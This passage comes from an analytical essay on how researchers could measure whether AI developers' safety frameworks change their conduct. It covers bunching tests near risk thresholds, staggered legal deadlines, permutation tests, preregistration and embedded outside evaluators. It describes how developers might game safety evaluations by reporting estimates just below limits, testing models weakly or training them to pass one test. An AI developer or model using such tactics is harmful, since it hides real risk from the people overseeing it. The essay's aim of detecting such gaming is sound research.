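The method also assumes that the framework does not affect the comparison groups. If the adopter moved five people from uncovered to covered risks, the covered team gained 11 people because of the framework and the uncovered team lost five. The estimate of 16 adds the loss to the gain, although the company has only six more safeguard staff than it would have had without the framework. The non-adopter may also copy the adopter. If four of its new covered-risk staff joined for that reason, the true effect is 20.

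Good effects can spread too. In *Three's a crowd*, De Nicolò, Biondi and Mazzocchi (2026) found that tax credits for certain industries in the port areas of Campania, Italy, raised employment by about 6.8 per cent at the targeted firms and 3.8 per cent at others nearby. A standard triple difference understated the effect on the targeted firms because it subtracted growth that the policy had also caused.

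If a company began to worry about dangers its safety framework doesn't mention, that would be some of the best evidence of a self-fulfilling effect, but the company's extra care would make a triple-difference estimate smaller. De Nicolò and colleagues offer a method that measures effects on both the dangers a framework mentions and those it doesn't, but it needs a comparison group that the policy does not reach at all. Since AI developers copy one another, such a group may not exist.

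### Scores just below the limit

A high risk estimate can cost a developer months of sales, which gives its staff a reason to report an estimate just below the threshold. Economists test for such behaviour by checking whether cases cluster on the more favourable side of a limit, a pattern they call bunching. They first used the method on taxes, and *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016) reviews its spread to fields such as social insurance, education and regulation.

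Clusters at a limit are most convincing as evidence of reshaping when they move with the limit. *Causal Inference under Kink Bunching* (2024) examines a Chinese health insurance scheme with a ceiling on reimbursement. In 2011 the ceiling was 600 yuan, and an unusually large number of members had eligible expenses of about that amount. When the ceiling rose to 800 yuan in 2012, the cluster moved to 800.

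For AI, a researcher could collect every published test score that has a numerical limit and count those within 10 per cent of the limit on each side. Suppose 16 of 20 such scores fall below the limit and the rest above. If each score were equally likely to fall on either side, 16 or more would fall below it only about 0.6 per cent of the time.

That calculation assumes that scores would be spread evenly around the limit if it did not exist. It also assumes that the scores are independent, but successive models from one company tend to resemble each other. Marx (2018), in *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data*, found that standard methods overestimated bunching among charities, and warned that such errors can arise when an organisation's figures depend on its earlier ones. If the 20 scores came from five families of four models, and all four models in each family fell on the same side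 of the limit, the evidence would amount to four families out of five. Chance alone would produce at least four out of five about 19 per cent of the time.

A cluster also has several possible causes, and a study of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat separated them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared the readings of auditors, whom the factories chose and paid, with those of independent inspectors who measured the same factories' emissions. The table shows the results for airborne particles.

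| Readings | Auditors | Independent inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit | 73% | 19% |
| Above the limit | 7% | 59% |

The inspectors did not find the cluster of emissions just below the limit that the auditors had reported. They would have found it if the factories had reduced their emissions to just below the limit, or if the regulator had set the limit just above what the factories already emitted. The auditors had therefore been reporting false figures.

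AI developers could produce a cluster in the same three ways. A developer might make a model safer until it complied, which would be reshaping. It might choose a limit just above the model's score, which would be text adjustment. Or it might test the model weakly. The EU Code makes text adjustment harder to judge, because it requires developers to define at least one level of risk that their model has not reached.

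An outside evaluator could repeat the test with new questions. The score would stay low if the model really was safer, but would probably rise if the company had tested it weakly or trained it to pass one particular test. Dated versions of the framework would show whether the limit had changed.

Many of the most important verdicts contain no number. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report using non-public material and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey of model use provided little evidence about overall risk. This second opinion is valuable, but a bunching test would need Anthropic and METR each to estimate the probability that a model had crossed a threshold.

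Another test would be to have people reassess Anthropic's older models without knowing the original verdicts. If the threat of an automatic pause led staff to lower their estimates of danger, the new estimates should be higher. The assessors would have to use only the evidence available at the time, since later discoveries could also raise the estimates.

### Deadlines that arrive at different times

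Legal deadlines help to rule out selection, because the legislature and not the company chooses when a law takes effect.

Researchers can learn a lot from a rule that is introduced in stages, as one was in German banking. From 2007, large banks could use their own estimates of a borrower's default risk to calculate how much capital they needed, but only for groups of loans whose risk models the supervisor had approved. Because approvals came at different times, *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) could compare two banks' estimates for the same borrower in the same year, only one of which affected capital requirements.

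Banks' estimates of loan risk were 22 to 29 per cent lower where those estimates determined how much capital the banks had to hold. Losses on those loans were no lower, and interest rates were similar or higher, which suggests that the banks knew about the risk. Estimates for existing loans did not fall significantly when the new rule was applied to them. The underestimation was worse among loans made after the reform, so a researcher who looked only for changes in existing estimates would have missed much of the problem. If the same happens with dangerous-capability tests, they will become less accurate for new models once the results have consequences, which would be a self-defeating effect.

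Legal duties on AI developers also take effect in stages, first in the EU, then in California and next in New York. But these laws apply to whole companies, so researchers cannot compare regulated and unregulated models within one developer the way they compared loans. Most leading developers operate in all three places, which leaves few good comparison companies.

Developers may also change before a deadline, as could happen with New York's 72-hour limit for reporting incidents. Suppose a company takes an average of 12 days to report an incident in spring 2026, introduces a faster system in the autumn that reduces this to 4, and takes 3 days in 2027. The law's estimated effect would be an improvement of one day if 2027 were compared with late 2026, but nine days if it were compared with the spring.

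Ortiz-Villavicencio and Sant'Anna advise researchers to use an earlier starting date when people know about a policy in advance. The right date is hard to choose. It might be when the legislature passed the bill or when the company's lawyers read it. An earlier date also leaves more time for other causes to affect the result. In this example, the July attack on Hugging Face might have contributed more to the faster system than the New York bill did. Companies could also prepare for a deadline by loosening their frameworks, and a researcher who used the loosened text as the starting point would miss the change.

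### What twelve companies can show

Suppose a researcher treats Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as three early adopters among the twelve companies with frameworks, and ranks the twelve by how much their testing time has grown since May 2024. There are 220 ways to choose three companies from twelve:

(12 × 11 × 10) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 220

A permutation test counts how many of these groups of three would have done at least as well as the real early adopters. The smallest possible p-value (the probability of a result at least this strong if early adoption made no difference) is 1 in 220, which would occur if the early adopters took the top three places.

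| Ranks of the three early adopters | Groups doing at least as well, by sum of ranks | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 0.5% |
| 1, 2, 4 | 2 | 0.9% |
| 1, 2, 6 | 7 | 3.2% |
| 1, 3, 7 | 16 | 7.3% |

A single result with a 1 in 220 probability of arising by chance would be fairly strong evidence against chance. But a researcher who measured many outcomes would probably find one that favoured the early adopters by luck. The simplest correction divides the usual 5 per cent significance threshold by the number of outcomes. With 12 outcomes, the threshold becomes 0.42 per cent, and even a perfect ranking would not meet it, because 1 in 220 is about 0.45 per cent.

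Zhu faced a stricter version of this limit when testing whether changelogs written as lists reveal more than those written as prose. Zhu had eight revisions, three described in prose and five in lists. These labels can be arranged in only 56 ways, so the p-value could not have been lower than 1 in 56, or about 0.018. The observed p-value was 0.13.

Data on more launches from the same companies would make the estimate for each company more precise, but the sample would still include only twelve companies. A low p-value also does not rule out selection, because the companies that actually adopted early were leading developers that may have expected to reach dangerous capabilities sooner.

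### Predictions, records and interviews

With so few companies, a researcher can easily find a pattern after the fact and invent a reason for it. She can prevent this by publishing her predictions before she sees the results (preregistration). She might predict that the next time a developer finds that a model has crossed a threshold, it will give testers at least ten more days than they had for its previous model. She would also say what would count against a framework effect, such as the developer giving the same extra time to a model that crossed no threshold.

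She would need to save the exact framework in force on that day. Zhu compiled a public collection of framework versions and stored a digital fingerprint of each file so that anyone can detect a later change. Companies had replaced nine files without changing the version label, and two of those replacements materially changed a commitment.

Internal records could show what managers planned before the framework affected them. Launch calendars show original dates, and budget requests show the reasons teams gave for wanting money. Staff may cite the framework merely to persuade their managers, so comparing similar requests would be more informative. If managers approved eight of ten requests that cited a clause but only three of ten that did not, citing the clause probably helped, unless staff cited it mainly in their strongest requests.

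Interviews can fill gaps in the records, especially about launches that nobody formally proposed because they expected a refusal. A researcher should question product managers as well as safety staff, and ask what they remember before showing them any documents. She should also speak to people who lost arguments or left the company.

Employees may be afraid to speak openly. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed the company had dismissed them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. One said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed that account, but employees who believe it may still decline an interview.

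### Who could obtain the evidence?

Evaluators who work inside a company are best placed to see its records. METR has a team of six with employee-level access at Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that six people cannot audit a leading developer and will struggle to read everything available to them. But a study of one framework clause would require reading far fewer documents than a full audit.

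Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo may publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. A product manager's account of a launch that never happened would be particularly hard to publish, because there may be no document to support it.

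An exercise covering several developers would be more useful for comparisons. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. A similar exercise could collect data on testing times and overruled objections at all four companies, using the same definitions.

Commercial auditors could collect the same information, but developers currently choose them. Anthropic is paying Accenture's AI business, Faculty, to act as an embedded evaluator, and Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Duflo and colleagues tested an alternative in the Gujarat experiment. They assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, had inspectors recheck a sample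 of their readings, and later linked their pay to accuracy. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely than the others to report a false pass. The researchers introduced the changes together, so they could not tell how much each contributed.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the negotiations who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators publish because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before control their own conclusions and publications, though it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve whole reports. In research on frameworks, an evaluator could often publish how many days a launch was delayed without revealing how the model works.

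Zhu points out that the EU AI Office, which oversees the Code, could use the framework updates it receives to measure how fully each company explains its revisions. Those updates would show changes in the text, but the office would also need launch records to compare the text with what each company did.

Courts can order a company to produce internal emails and minutes during a lawsuit. State officials may have grounds to sue OpenAI, which made 20 concessions to the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission when making safety and security decisions. A lawsuit about a breach could reveal whether a framework influenced a launch, but such cases would over-represent failures, as accident inquiries do.

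### When observation changes the result

A company that knows an evaluator is recording how long it gives testers may give them more time. Suppose testers would have 10 days without a framework, 14 with one, and 20 with both a framework and an evaluator. A researcher who compared the 10 days with the 20 would attribute 10 extra days to the framework, although it accounts for only 4.

Observation could also make the evidence worse. Reuters reports that negotiators have discussed having company employees watch the embedded evaluators at work, which might discourage staff from speaking frankly. Managers who know that outsiders will count overruled objections may ask staff to raise concerns in person instead of in writing.

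In Gujarat, factories knew that an inspector might recheck the auditor's readings, but not when. Factories under the reformed audits reduced their pollution, probably because they expected the regulator to receive more accurate reports. A regulator would welcome the same response from AI developers, but a researcher studying a framework would have to separate its effect from that of inspection. The researcher could, for example, choose at random which launches evaluators observe and compare them with the company's records of the rest. Records from before the evaluators arrived would be especially useful, because staff were less likely to have written them with an outside reader in mind.
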